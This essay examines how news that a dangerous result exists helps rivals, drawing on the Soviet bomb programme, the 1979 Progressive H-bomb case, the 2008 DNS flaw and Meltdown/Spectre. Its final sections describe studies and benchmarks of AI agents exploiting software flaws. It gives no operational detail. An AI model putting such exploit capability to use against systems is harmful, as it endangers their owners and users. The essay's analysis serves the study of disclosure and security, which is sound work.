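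Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project make the Soviet Union a poor test of Wiener's claim. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, without saying what it was. This revealed little more than the weapon's existence, but Stalin's agents had already been describing the weapon for years. The Soviets had at least three major spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, according to Wellerstein's interview.

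Hiroshima changed the Soviet bomb programme quickly. In 1943 the programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, by Ord's figures. On 20 August 1945 the Soviet leadership set up a special committee for the bomb under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police. Wellerstein says the Soviets had been thinking about a bomb since about 1943 but didn't really start trying to build one until 1945.

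The explosions at Hiroshima and Nagasaki were useful to Beria partly because they confirmed that the Americans had built what his spies had been describing. He feared that the spies were double agents and that his own scientists were lying, so he set separate teams to work on the same problems and gave them stolen results, which he attributed to invented Soviet laboratories. He then wanted the first Soviet bomb to copy the one dropped on Nagasaki, because he knew that it worked. A rival without spies would have learned from the same explosions that some design worked, but would still have had to find one.

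Hiroshima also made the bomb more desirable. It showed that a rival power had a weapon that could destroy a city and was willing to use it. Stimson warned Truman in September 1945 that an American and British monopoly would almost certainly provoke "feverish activity" by the Soviets. He attributed this to distrust, not to new confidence that a bomb could work. In the search model, a rival who values the prize more will start searching at a lower prior probability of success, so the Soviets might have stepped up their work even if they had learned nothing from Hiroshima about feasibility. Hiroshima changed the bomb's perceived value and feasibility at the same time, so no later evidence can separate the two effects.

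### What saved the Soviets time

The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which would mean that espionage saved them about two or three years. Wellerstein is not sure that it saved much time, because Beria's distrust made the scientists repeat the American experiments. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, estimated that the uranium Soviet troops found in Germany brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year, according to Ord.

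Ord gives no figure in years for the Smyth Report, but he thinks it would have greatly helped many other countries, since it covered uranium separation, reactor construction and plutonium production. The Soviets already knew much of this and used the report mainly to check what their spies had told them. But the editors accidentally drew their attention to a problem that can shut down a reactor. The first edition mentioned the problem, and the editors removed the sentence from the second. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and realised from the deletion, more than from the original sentence, that the problem mattered.

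No comparable estimate seems to exist for the news of Hiroshima, and it would be hard to make one. The time savings also can't simply be added together. According to Wellerstein, the Soviets spent most of their time looking for uranium. They used forced labour to mine ore with less than 1 per cent uranium, when an American mine needed about 5 per cent to be profitable. A faster answer to a design question would not have brought the test any closer while they were waiting for uranium. This is one reason to be cautious about the larger estimates of the time saved by espionage, and equally about any estimate for the news.

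An episode from 1943 comes closer to showing the effect of a bare signal. Three years earlier, Soviet physicists had concluded that a reactor could not run on natural uranium, because they had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and the material that slows the neutrons. Spies then reported that the Americans and the British were working on reactors with natural uranium. Ord writes that the Soviets now considered other arrangements and found the best one almost immediately. They were like the rival in the search model who has tried the obvious approaches and given up. However, the spies' report concerned a particular kind of reactor, so it was much more specific than the news that somebody had a bomb.

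### A design on paper

Wiener's third premise holds only if a rival can do the remaining work. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California began testing one part of this premise in the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to acquire the bomb. Three physicists with recent doctorates and no experience of weapons tried to design a nuclear explosive from unclassified sources. When they wanted the result of an experiment, they described the experiment in writing and the laboratory's specialists told them what would probably happen. They finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work, and later told journalists that the laboratory had judged their design workable and about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

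Three beginners had thus done on paper what had occupied some of the world's best physicists at Los Alamos. This supports Wiener's view that talent was widespread, but it is much weaker evidence about how much it helped to know that a bomb was feasible. The three had twenty years of published nuclear physics to draw on, including the Smyth Report, and no comparison group used the same literature while believing that nobody had ever built a bomb. The specialists' answers also spared them experiments that a real programme would have had to run, and they did not have to produce any uranium-235 or plutonium.

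In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged the idea that feasibility was the bomb's main secret. Drawing on interviews with American weapons designers, they argued that the work depends on tacit knowledge. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, much of this knowledge would die with them, and a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb even with the documents in front of it. They noted that countries that built a bomb after 1945 had already had to reinvent it in many ways. Although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, Britain needed more than five years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952.

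Gordin points out that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, although every later country knew that it could be done and the Americans did not. This fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument well, since if doubt had been most of the difficulty, we might expect at least one later country to have been faster. But these countries had less money, less uranium or less urgency, and any of those could explain their slower pace just as well as a lack of tacit knowledge could. Each might also have taken much longer if it had not known that a bomb was possible. And the Soviet Union took only four years to reinvent the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi give good reason to think that a rival must redo much of the work, but that is compatible with Wiener's prediction that others would need only a few years.

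### Money, plants and the decision to start

For a country without the materials, obtaining them was the larger obstacle. Ord puts the cost of the American programme to the end of August 1945 at $1.83 billion. About 60 per cent went to Oak Ridge, the site in Tennessee that mainly separated uranium-235, and 20 per cent to Hanford, which made plutonium. All the scientific work, theoretical and practical, came to 8 per cent. So even an announcement that made all the science unnecessary would have saved a rival less than a tenth of the money. Ord warns that the dollar figures understate the difficulty of the science, because no country could have found many more elite scientists during the war at any price.

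A rival could have saved far more by learning which approach to take. The Americans pursued uranium and plutonium bombs in parallel because they weren't sure either would be ready in time. The uranium route cost about three times as much and produced fewer bombs. A rival who knew beforehand that the plutonium route worked could have skipped most of the spending at Oak Ridge. Nobody could have learned that from Hiroshima alone, but the Smyth Report described both routes.

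Ord sets out the bomb's prerequisites as a tree, in which some steps are required and others are alternatives. Its main branches show where the news could have helped.

| Prerequisite | How it went before Hiroshima | What the news that a bomb worked could add |
|---|---|---|
| Fission and the chain reaction | Scientists had published both by April 1939 | Nothing |
| Major political commitment | The Americans took more than three years to make one | A government no longer has to fear paying for nothing |
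| A workable reactor | The Germans and the Soviets each made an error that stopped them | A reason to look for the error, with no hint of where it is |
| Uranium and the plants to process it | Oak Ridge and Hanford took 80 per cent of American spending | A reason to pay, but no ore and no plants |
| Design of the bomb | A small share of the cost, but it needed scarce experts | A reason to persist, but no design |

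Knowing that a bomb would work could have a very large effect on political commitment. The Americans needed six and a half years from the discovery of fission to a working bomb. By Ord's count, they spent half a year with no serious government involvement, three years with a minor commitment and the last three with a major one. In the middle period, the head of the government's uranium committee received a British study of how to make a bomb and filed it away without showing it to his scientists. If American leaders had known in early 1939 that a bomb would work, and had made a major commitment immediately, they would have saved 3.5 of the 6.5 years, or 54 per cent.

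That is very close to Wiener's fifty per cent, but it is a generous estimate, because during those years scientists discovered plutonium and did other work that a crash programme would also have needed. The saving in money is negligible, because the three years of minor commitment cost $15 million, less than 1 per cent of the total.

Wiener's figure is therefore most plausible for a government that has capable physicists, access to uranium and enough money, but is not yet convinced that a bomb is feasible. The Soviet Union only partly fit this description in August 1945, because its spies had removed much of the doubt and it was short of uranium. The news made the bomb Stalin's top priority, but the physics came from spies, publications and the Soviets' own experiments.

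## The Progressive case: existence, concept and confirmation

The world learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked, and within a week the Smyth Report explained much of how. These two disclosures were much further apart for the hydrogen bomb, which draws energy from fusing light atomic nuclei and can be far more powerful. By the mid-1950s everyone knew that hydrogen bombs existed, but the governments that had them kept the central idea secret for decades. In 1979 the American government sued The Progressive, a small political magazine, to stop it from explaining that idea. In the decision, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 467 F. Supp. 990, Warren (1979) observed that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb, although the United States had first exploded one some twenty-six years earlier.

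Robert Warren, the federal judge in Milwaukee who wrote that, took it as a sign that the secret was hard to find. His count is weaker evidence than it seems, because most governments had never tried to build a hydrogen bomb. A country needs a fission bomb first, and by 1979 only six countries had openly tested one. Five of them had gone on to build hydrogen bombs, and the sixth, India, had held a single fission test, in 1974.

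### How the five got there

The dates below come from Billaud and Journé's *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (2008). From 1962 to 1966, Pierre Billaud ran the centre that designed France's nuclear weapons.

| Country | First fission test | First thermonuclear test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 12 August 1953 | 4 years |
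| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 15 May 1957 | 4 years 7 months |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |

Three of the four later countries covered this stretch faster than the United States, whereas no later country built a fission bomb faster than the Manhattan Project. This is weaker evidence for Wiener than it looks, because the American time includes more than four years before President Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb's development in 1950. The first test came less than three years after his order, about as long as China needed for the whole stretch.

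Two of the dates are also doubtful. The Soviet device of 1953 was a different and much weaker design, and the Soviets did not explode a bomb in the megaton range until November 1955. The British date depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, casts doubt on press reports of the 1957 tests. On Saturday 1 June, the Manchester Guardian printed an account of the second explosion, datelined aboard a naval ship in the Pacific. The test had taken place only the day before, too late for a real dispatch to make that edition. Someone had presumably prepared the favourable account in advance, so a rival had reason to be wary of it.

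Historians still argue about where the Soviets got the idea for the hydrogen bomb. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, argued that the spy Klaus Fuchs could not have supplied it. According to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*, they found that Fuchs had passed on an early design that turned out to be unworkable, and that the crucial insight came after he had gone to prison. They thought the Americans had given the secret away through fallout from the 1952 test, which a competent scientist could analyse. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, agreed at once when they put this to him. Carson Mark, who took over from Bethe there in 1947, doubted that anyone could work backwards from the debris to the design, and *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb* (1991) also disputes the claim. Edward Teller, who devised the American design with Stanislaw Ulam,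 believed that the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov was clever enough to have invented it unaided. A later book, *The Nuclear Express*, blames another spy at Los Alamos, but historians quoted in an article carried by the History News Network called its case sketchy.

The 1952 explosion was hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Even without fallout or spies, the Soviets could infer from this that a better design existed than the one they tried nine months later. The explosion revealed the weapon's power as well as its existence, and nobody could have hidden that power while still holding the test.

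France knew more than that and still took the longest. Billaud writes that, compared with the Americans of 1948, he and his colleagues knew that hydrogen bombs worked and what fuel they used, understood the reactions, and had powerful computers. They also had rough sizes, weights and yields for the American weapons at NATO bases in Europe, but this information was so cryptic that they didn't know what to do with it. In 1965 the head of the fusion branch wanted all the centre's computing power for a better simulation program. Billaud thought they lacked an idea instead, and removed him.

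Part of the delay was political, though. The defence ministry refused to pay for thermonuclear research, and the French authorities did not support it until 1966. Once they did, France was as quick as any other country. Its scientists found the solution in 1967 and tested it the next year.

Billaud and Journé also report that a "timely tip from a foreign source" hastened the French test. *Brainpower matters French H-bomb* (2019), a blog post about their article, takes the source to be British and asks whether France needed the help, since it already had Michel Carayol, whom the post calls the father of the French bomb. That depends on what the French had worked out before the tip arrived. The tip was a disclosure of the general approach if it gave them the idea, and a confirmation if it told them which of their own ideas to pursue. A confirmation here means a signal, from someone who knows,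 that a guess already in circulation is right. The American lawsuit depended on the same distinction.

### Morland's six months

The Progressive, a monthly published in Madison, Wisconsin, had about 40,000 subscribers and had long opposed the arms race. In 1978 its editors commissioned an article about nuclear secrecy from Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former air force pilot who had taken only a few science courses at university. Morland, who had no security clearance, set out to find the idea behind the hydrogen bomb. In *The H-Bomb Secret*, Morland (1979) describes piecing the account together from books, recruitment brochures, environmental impact statements, interviews and his own speculation. He also toured the factories that made the parts. A student's chance remark after one of his talks meant little to him at the time but later helped him solve the problem.

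Morland then checked his guesses with people who might know. The magazine said it had printed no technical fact without at least two knowledgeable sources, and Morland wrote that people "in a position to know" had confirmed the general accuracy of his account. So he was collecting confirmations well before the government intervened, though his readers would have had only his word for them.

Experts without access to the secret couldn't tell whether he was right. In *Born Secret*, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) describe reviewing a draft for the magazine in February 1979. All four were physicists at Argonne, a government laboratory that did not design weapons. They found serious errors and also a couple of concepts that had never occurred to them. The general layout seemed reasonable, but they could not say how closely it matched a real weapon, or even a workable one. The draft contained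 no numbers. They thought a country starting from the article would still need a development programme costing billions of dollars.

Another copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the editors not to publish and then gave the draft to the Department of Energy, which was responsible for nuclear secrets. On 27 February the magazine itself sent the department a copy and asked it to verify the article's technical accuracy. Department officials refused, told the editors that parts of the article were secret, and offered to help rewrite them. The editors declined the offer. The government filed suit on 8 March, and the next day Warren issued a temporary restraining order that barred publication.

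He first offered the two sides mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and journalists, because he doubted that anyone could resolve such a conflict well in open court, but the magazine refused. On 26 March he announced a preliminary injunction to keep the article out of print until the courts had settled the case, and on 28 March he signed the formal findings. He believed that no American court had ever stopped a publication in this way before.

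By September, Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer whose hobby was nuclear weapons, had written his own description of the bomb in a letter to a senator. The department classified the letter and on 15 September got an order against the Daily Californian, a student newspaper at Berkeley that had a copy. The Madison Press Connection printed the letter in full the next day. On 17 September the Justice Department said it would drop its cases against the Daily Californian and The Progressive. An appeals court lifted the injunction against The Progressive on 28 September, and the magazine published Morland's article unchanged in its November issue.

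### Secret from birth

The government could sue over an article made from public sources because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "restricted data" broadly. The term covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear materials that go into them, or the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies no matter who produced the data, and no official has to stamp a document first. On this reading, a private citizen who works out a weapon principle has created a secret. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act forbids anyone to communicate restricted data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage.

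DeVolpi and colleagues doubted that this doctrine was constitutional when it covered ideas the government had never owned. The courts never decided the question, because the government dropped the case before the appeals court could rule.

In practice the doctrine could cover questions as well as answers. In October 1978 Ronald Dellums, a congressman from California, wrote to the Department of Energy to ask why it expected a shortage of plutonium. By Morland's account, the department replied that it couldn't answer most of his questions in public, and that the list of questions was itself secret.

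### Blind alleys

Warren wrote that the article was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide to building a bomb, since a country would also need large and sophisticated industry and a group of imaginative scientists. But he worried that it might be "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys" and so help a medium-sized nation move faster. He noted that in the late 1930s French physicists had left a simple point out of an equation for the nuclear chain reaction, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He concluded that once people have the basic concepts, the rest "may easily follow".

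That last step is doubtful, since a concept supplies neither materials nor the tacit knowledge that weapons designers rely on. But Warren's main point was about the concept rather than existence. Everyone already knew that a hydrogen bomb could be built, so the article was valuable because it showed which approach worked.

The government's most impressive affidavit came from Bethe, who swore that the concepts in the manuscript did not appear in the public literature and that he did not believe scientists outside the government weapons programmes knew them. The defence replied that any diligent person could collect them, and that other countries had either done so already or had the chance. One defence witness claimed in an affidavit that a competent reader would reach Morland's ideas "not within years, but within hours". The magazine printed an excerpt from that affidavit in *The United States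 vs. The Progressive* in May 1979.

Warren answered that collecting public facts takes skill, since Morland had needed to recognise which facts were relevant and make the right guesses. Warren also cited the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine. But this example supports the other side almost as much, because a foreign government that hires several capable people can presumably learn a good deal from a library.

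Warren gave most weight to the consequences of a mistake. Wrongly blocking the article would damage press freedom, but later judges could repair that damage, whereas nobody could undo a nuclear war that publication might contribute to. Because the second mistake would be so much worse, he didn't need to be sure how much the article would help someone build a hydrogen bomb.

### Bethe and Kidder

Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist at the Livermore laboratory who testified for the defence, thought Bethe had signed without seeing all the evidence. The two argued by letter from April to July 1979. Morland (2002) published the exchange in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* after the government declassified the secret parts.

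Kidder based his case mainly on fusion power research. In 1976 a visiting Soviet physicist, L. I. Rudakov, had spoken openly to American scientists about a principle that the US government treated as secret. A trade magazine described it, and *Science* reported that the work was classified in the United States and had some connection with hydrogen bombs. By 1977 German fusion researchers were discussing the principle with Kidder, and the Japanese had published on it. Kidder concluded that there had been no real secret since mid-1976.

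Bethe considered the same documents separately. The trade magazine did not mention bombs, and *Science* mentioned them without describing the method. A foreign scientist would have to find both articles and be "very astute" to connect them, and in Bethe's experience the most creative scientists didn't read very much. He worried about countries such as South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists might not be quite good enough to find the principle on their own. Germany and Japan could probably find it, but they didn't worry him because they had decided against nuclear weapons.

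Kidder thought this inconsistent. If the secret was as vital as three cabinet secretaries had sworn, a government that wanted it would set up a competent study group and search the literature systematically. He saw no chance that such a group would miss the articles or fail to draw the conclusion from them. Bethe accepted that their disagreement came down to whether someone would read the documents together or separately. He conceded that one of Kidder's exhibits was relevant, but called it a "slow leak" compared with the "blow-out" that Morland's article would be.

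That difference matters more than Kidder allowed. A country's scientists do not form a study group until somebody authorises one, and Bethe feared that an easy road to the hydrogen bomb might persuade governments that had renounced nuclear weapons to reconsider. Kidder replied that a hydrogen bomb requires an unpredictable number of nuclear tests, at least one of them large, and that the political consequences of those tests would matter far more than a magazine article. Bethe found this reasonable, but said he believed in "defense in depth" and wanted to keep the first line as long as possible.

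Bethe and Kidder also disagreed about France. Bethe thought the long French delay showed how well keeping the principle secret had worked, although he overstated the delay as ten years by misdating the first French atomic test to 1958. Kidder said other causes might explain it. Billaud's account supports both of them. The ministry's refusal to pay is the sort of cause Kidder had in mind, but the scientists who kept thinking about the problem were stuck because they lacked the concept, as Bethe supposed.

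In his last note to Kidder, Bethe said he still disagreed about the French, but wrote, "On exhibits 3 and 5, you are right." Exhibit 3 was the Science article, and exhibit 5 was an encyclopedia entry by Teller with diagrams that the government's own rules treated as secret. Kidder believes Bethe was admitting that the secret had been public for years. The note may mean that, but it is one handwritten line about two documents, and Bethe never withdrew his affidavit.

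### How the lawsuit confirmed the guess

Before March 1979, Morland's article was one amateur's account of how the bomb might work, and other accounts were circulating. Fusion magazine printed much of the same material in technical language that month, and the government ignored it. Jack Rosengren, a weapons consultant, then swore in a public affidavit for the government that Morland had gone far beyond any earlier publication in identifying the design in the American stockpile. According to the government's affidavits, many very different designs were feasible, earlier publications had mixed correct hints with incorrect ones, and the American type was far superior to any other.

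This may have been more useful to a foreign weapons designer than the article was. DeVolpi and colleagues wrote that neither they nor anyone else could have deduced from public information that Morland was essentially correct, and that without official verification his material had almost no value to another country. They complained to a senator about the breach. The department responded by classifying their letter, and the Daily Californian printed it.

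In the search model, if ten designs are equally likely and everyone knows that one of them works, the news that a hydrogen bomb exists carries no bits. A trustworthy statement that the third design is the right one carries 3.3 bits and cuts the average search from 5.5 trials to one. The article added a design to the list, and the lawsuit gave readers a reason to try it first.

In June the defence asked Warren to lift the injunction, partly because newspapers had since printed similar ideas and partly because the government had mistakenly declassified two secret reports, which had sat for years on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In his ruling of 15 June, Warren quoted an earlier court's view that it is one thing for a reporter to guess and "quite another thing" for an official who knows to say that it is so. He used this against the magazine, reasoning that the newspaper stories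 were speculation and so had not made the secret public. He did not apply the same distinction to the government's affidavits or to his own opinions, which described Morland's account as accurate. In the June ruling he also named the three concepts at issue and said which of them the public literature had not revealed.

Official confirmation can also spread mistakes. Kidder thought Rosengren had gone too far, because the article described one basic concept correctly and its drawing was more likely to mislead a designer than to help. A country that trusted the affidavit completely might have copied the errors along with the insight. But the litigation later corrected some of them. Defence lawyers with clearances discussed the article's faults in their briefs, and in September the government allowed some of those passages into the public record. Morland learned from one passage that he had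 left out an important step, and he published a correction in December.

The magazine's editors said in November that the attempt to suppress the article had disclosed far more technical information than the article contained. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the court record supports them. Hansen drew on Rosengren's affidavit when he wrote the letter that ended the case. When the Justice Department dropped the case, it explained that a Madison newspaper had published restricted data, which publicly confirmed that Hansen had got it right too.

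### What an official can say

An official's response to a published guess confirms nothing if it would have been the same whether the guess was right or wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers give a guess a 10 per cent chance of being right, and that the government sues over half of all right guesses and 1 per cent of wrong ones. When it sues, readers should raise the chance to about 85 per cent. If it says "no comment" to every guess, the chance stays at 10 per cent. But if it denies half of the wrong guesses and says "no comment" to everything else, a "no comment" raises the chance to 18 per cent. Officials who want "no comment" to reveal nothing must therefore say it even when a guess is plainly wrong.

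In 1977, one of the German researchers described the classified approach to Kidder and asked whether their programme should pursue it or avoid it. Kidder said he couldn't comment on the speculation and advised them to study all the relevant physics without prejudice. This was a good answer, though the researcher already knew the approach was classified, and governments don't usually classify ideas that lead nowhere. American officials did worse after Rudakov's lectures. They telephoned the laboratories he had visited and told the scientists to keep the talk quiet and stay noncommittal, and Science reported the calls.

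If the government always stays silent, it can't stop anyone from publishing the truth. Kidder came to think that silence would have done less harm in Morland's case, and that if the government was going to lose, it should have let the article appear without comment. Bethe granted that the publicity gave other countries a reason to look into hydrogen bombs even if the article never appeared. But he said that a government that let any major secret go into print for fear of drawing attention to it would be in an intolerable position.

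Which side is right depends on what readers could do with the text alone. If they can check a claim themselves, as with a short program or a formula, official silence protects very little. A hydrogen bomb design is extremely expensive to check, so an unconfirmed one stays a guess for a long time, and silence would have protected a good deal. Sealing the affidavits would also have helped. The public would still have known about the lawsuit, but need not have learned that the design was the best in the stockpile.

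Hansen had noticed how much an official reaction could reveal. In the spring of 1979 he ran a contest in which amateurs designed hydrogen bombs from public sources, and he sent the entries to the Department of Energy for clearance. The first design that the department classified would win. This made the department's decisions work much like yes-or-no answers about whether a design was sound, and the department threatened to refer him to the FBI. It could have defeated the contest only by clearing every entry or by classifying so many bad designs that winning no longer indicated a good one.

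## Why announcements reveal more than existence

Discoverers who announce that a dangerous result exists usually also say who they are and what field the result is in, and often add what it cost or how to protect against it. These details can help a rival more than knowing that the result exists, because each one rules out places to look.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious flaw could be in any of 1,024 parts of the internet's software, and that everyone already assumes at least one part has one. Announcing that a flaw exists then gives a rival almost no information. If the discoverer says it is in the address lookup system, which has 32 parts, the rival gains 5 of the 10 bits needed to locate it. Naming the kind of attack might narrow the search to 4 parts, and describing the remedy might narrow it to 2. The rival then has 9 of the 10 bits, even though the discoverer has withheld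 every technical detail. In practice, a remedy often reveals the kind of attack, so the bits from each clue don't always add up.

Discoverers include these details because defenders need them. Nobody can install a repair without knowing which program to repair.

### Thirty days of silence

Early in 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates domain names into the numeric addresses that computers use. He told the companies that make DNS software, and they met secretly at Microsoft on 31 March. CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, contacted about 150 vendors, according to its timeline (CERT, 2008). On 8 July the vendors released patches and Kaminsky announced the flaw. He planned to give the details in early August at Black Hat, a security conference. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*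 reports that he asked other researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days, so that companies had time to secure their servers.

Kaminsky refused to describe the flaw at his press conference, but his answers to questions and a government alert had given researchers a good deal of information by that evening. *Researcher offers insight into DNS flaw* (Vamosi, 2008) reported the same day that Kaminsky said the numbers DNS uses to match replies to queries had too few possible values, and that he explained how the patch added more randomness. The alert, from the American government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, named the attack as cache poisoning, in which an attacker gets a DNS server to store a false address.

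| What was public on 8 July | What a researcher could infer |
|---|---|
| Many vendors had released patches together | The flaw was in the shared design, not in one company's code |
| The attack was a form of cache poisoning | The published work on cache poisoning was the place to start |
| It worked reliably, on a target of the attacker's choosing | Something removed the usual limits on such attacks |
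| The patch made replies harder to guess | The attack depended on guessing |
| The patches themselves | Anyone could compare the new code with the old |

On 21 July, thirteen days after the announcement, Thomas Dullien, a German security researcher known as Halvar Flake, posted a guess to a mailing list. In *DNS Speculation*, Flake (2008) wrote that he had done almost no work on network protocols and had been busy preparing for an exam. He had read a beginner's text on DNS for a few minutes every other evening or so, perhaps an hour or two in all. He called his idea "almost certainly wrong", but Dark Reading reported that several experts thought it was right, and Kaminsky reportedly said it was "close".

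Edge (2008) estimates in *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* that the flaw had gone unnoticed for around 25 years. The drop from 25 years to thirteen days supports Wiener less than it seems to, because very few people can have been searching for this flaw before July, and those who searched afterwards had all the information in the table. An announcement only that somebody had found a serious flaw somewhere in the internet would also have drawn attention, but it would have given Flake no reason to open a book about DNS.

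Flake also didn't work out the whole method. Later on 21 July, the security company Matasano, which had learned the details from Kaminsky in advance, posted a full explanation on its blog and soon took it down. In *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* (natron, 2008), a mailing-list member whose news reader had saved a copy wrote that Flake had come close and that Matasano had supplied the missing part. The public therefore got the method from a partial rederivation, which someone who already knew the method then confirmed and completed by leaking the details. Nobody can say how much longer outsiders would have needed on their own, but it may have been less time than the public record suggests. *DNS may be patched but danger still lurks* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2008) reports that people were working out the first details within two days of the announcement.

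Flake defended guessing in public by arguing that if an ordinary security researcher would need N days to find the flaw, a clever criminal with money at stake might need N/4. A ban on speculation doesn't slow the criminal down and only keeps everyone else from learning what N is, so they may believe they have a month when they have a day. This is a good reason for defenders not to rely on the full 30 days. It is a weaker reason to post the guess, because a post also gives the idea to criminals who would never have reached it, and Flake's post prompted the leak that revealed the rest. In *The DNS Vulnerability*, Schneier thought a leak was inevitable because too many people knew the details, and others who knew the general idea were "too smart not to speculate". He was surprised that the secret had lasted as long as it did.

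Kaminsky and the vendors expected attackers to study the patches, so they chose a repair that revealed as little as possible. Kaminsky said there were fifteen ways to carry out the attack and that the patch made all of them harder. A repair that fixed only the worst one would have revealed which it was. Edge notes that one DNS program had used the same repair for years and that researchers had long recommended it to the others, so a reader who saw only the code could have taken it for overdue maintenance. But the simultaneous emergency release by so many companies ruled out that explanation.

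### A patch without an announcement

Outsiders began to suspect the processor flaws now called Meltdown and Spectre before anyone had announced that they existed. The flaws affected chips from Intel, AMD and ARM, and could let a program read data it should not have been able to access. The companies involved kept the flaws secret for about seven months and agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. Google (2018), whose researchers had helped find them, published on 3 January instead, citing public reports and growing speculation in the press.

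Much of the speculation came from people watching Linux, an operating system whose developers work in public. The developers had to change the kernel, the core of the system, to guard against the flaws, and anyone could read the changes. Willison (2018) calls these patches the biggest public clues. Before anyone had disclosed the flaws, the Linux news site LWN remarked that the work had "all the markings of a security patch" that developers were rushing to finish by a deadline.

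Outsiders got another clue from the timing. Varma points out in *Why Intel investors should subscribe to the Linux Kernel Mailing List* that LWN had expected the change in version 4.16 of the kernel and thought even that was hurried. About ten days later, the developers moved it up to version 4.15. Varma took this as a clear sign of an emergency, although the public still didn't know what it was.

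Observers could thus tell from the patch which part of the system was in danger, and from the haste that the danger was serious. Their inference was stronger than Flyorov's because they could read the code of the fix, while he had only noticed that articles on fission were missing. Even so, many companies and individuals kept the secret until six days before the agreed date, so the clues shortened their lead time only slightly. Those six days mattered to the people still working on repairs. An interviewee told All About Circuits that many of them were still testing their patches because they thought they had until the 9th.

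### Measuring what a description adds

Researchers can test how much a description of a flaw helps an attacker by varying what they tell an AI agent. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) asked AI agents to exploit 15 flaws that were already public. The agent built on GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87 per cent) when given each flaw's short description from a public catalogue, but only one (7 per cent) without the descriptions.

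Fifteen is a small sample, but the gap is too wide to be chance. The study also shows that information helps little if the solver can't use it. The other models Fang and colleagues tested, including GPT-3.5, had the same descriptions and exploited nothing. Both numbers are out of date, because GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones need less help. But a description still helps most when a solver is able to finish the job but can't find the starting point alone.

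Later benchmarks vary how much help the agent gets. *CyberGym* (2025) has 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. In the main task, an agent gets a program's code and a description of the flaw, and must write a test that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. The best combinations of agent and model in 2025 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. The benchmark's four levels of difficulty differ only in what the agent is told. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses the level with the code and a description because it is the most like real work, in which a developer must reproduce a problem from a bug report. The two levels above it give away part of the solution, one by adding a record of the crash and the other by adding the repair itself.

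*AgentCyberRange* (2026) similarly divides its website tasks into levels by how much information the agent gets. At the lowest level, the agent gets only the site's address. At the next, it also learns which pages have flaws, and at the highest, it learns what kind of flaw each page has.

These scales are useful because they match what real announcements contain. The 2008 alert described the type of flaw and the fix, so a researcher that July was nearer the top of such a scale than the bottom.

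However, neither benchmark measures how much it helps an agent to know only that a flaw exists. Every program in CyberGym has a flaw, and agents in AgentCyberRange are instructed to find as many as they can. Even an agent at the lowest level has therefore been told, in effect, that flaws exist. To measure the effect of knowing this, an experimenter would have to mix flawed programs with sound ones and tell only half the agents which were flawed.

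### Seeing the code and knowing there is a flaw

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave technical details only for some of the flaws that developers had already patched.

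For the unpatched flaws, the announcement came close to revealing only that they existed. Hardly any security expert believed that the major operating systems were free of unknown flaws, so experts learned almost nothing new from this, and "every major operating system" narrows the search very little. The claim that a general-purpose model could find such flaws on its own was far more surprising. It gave both attackers and defenders an approach to try, though it didn't show them where in the code to look.

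A test by the security company AISLE seemed to show that this approach didn't need Anthropic's model. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company took flaws that Anthropic had published, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models that anyone can download. All eight models detected the best-known flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD. One of them used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

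Critics objected to the word "isolated". *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the models were told where to look and were given hints and a description of the flaw. A commenter under *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw, when the hard part is finding the needle in a haystack. By the commenter's count, the models reported a flaw in all 18 cases that had one and in 12 of the 18 that didn't.

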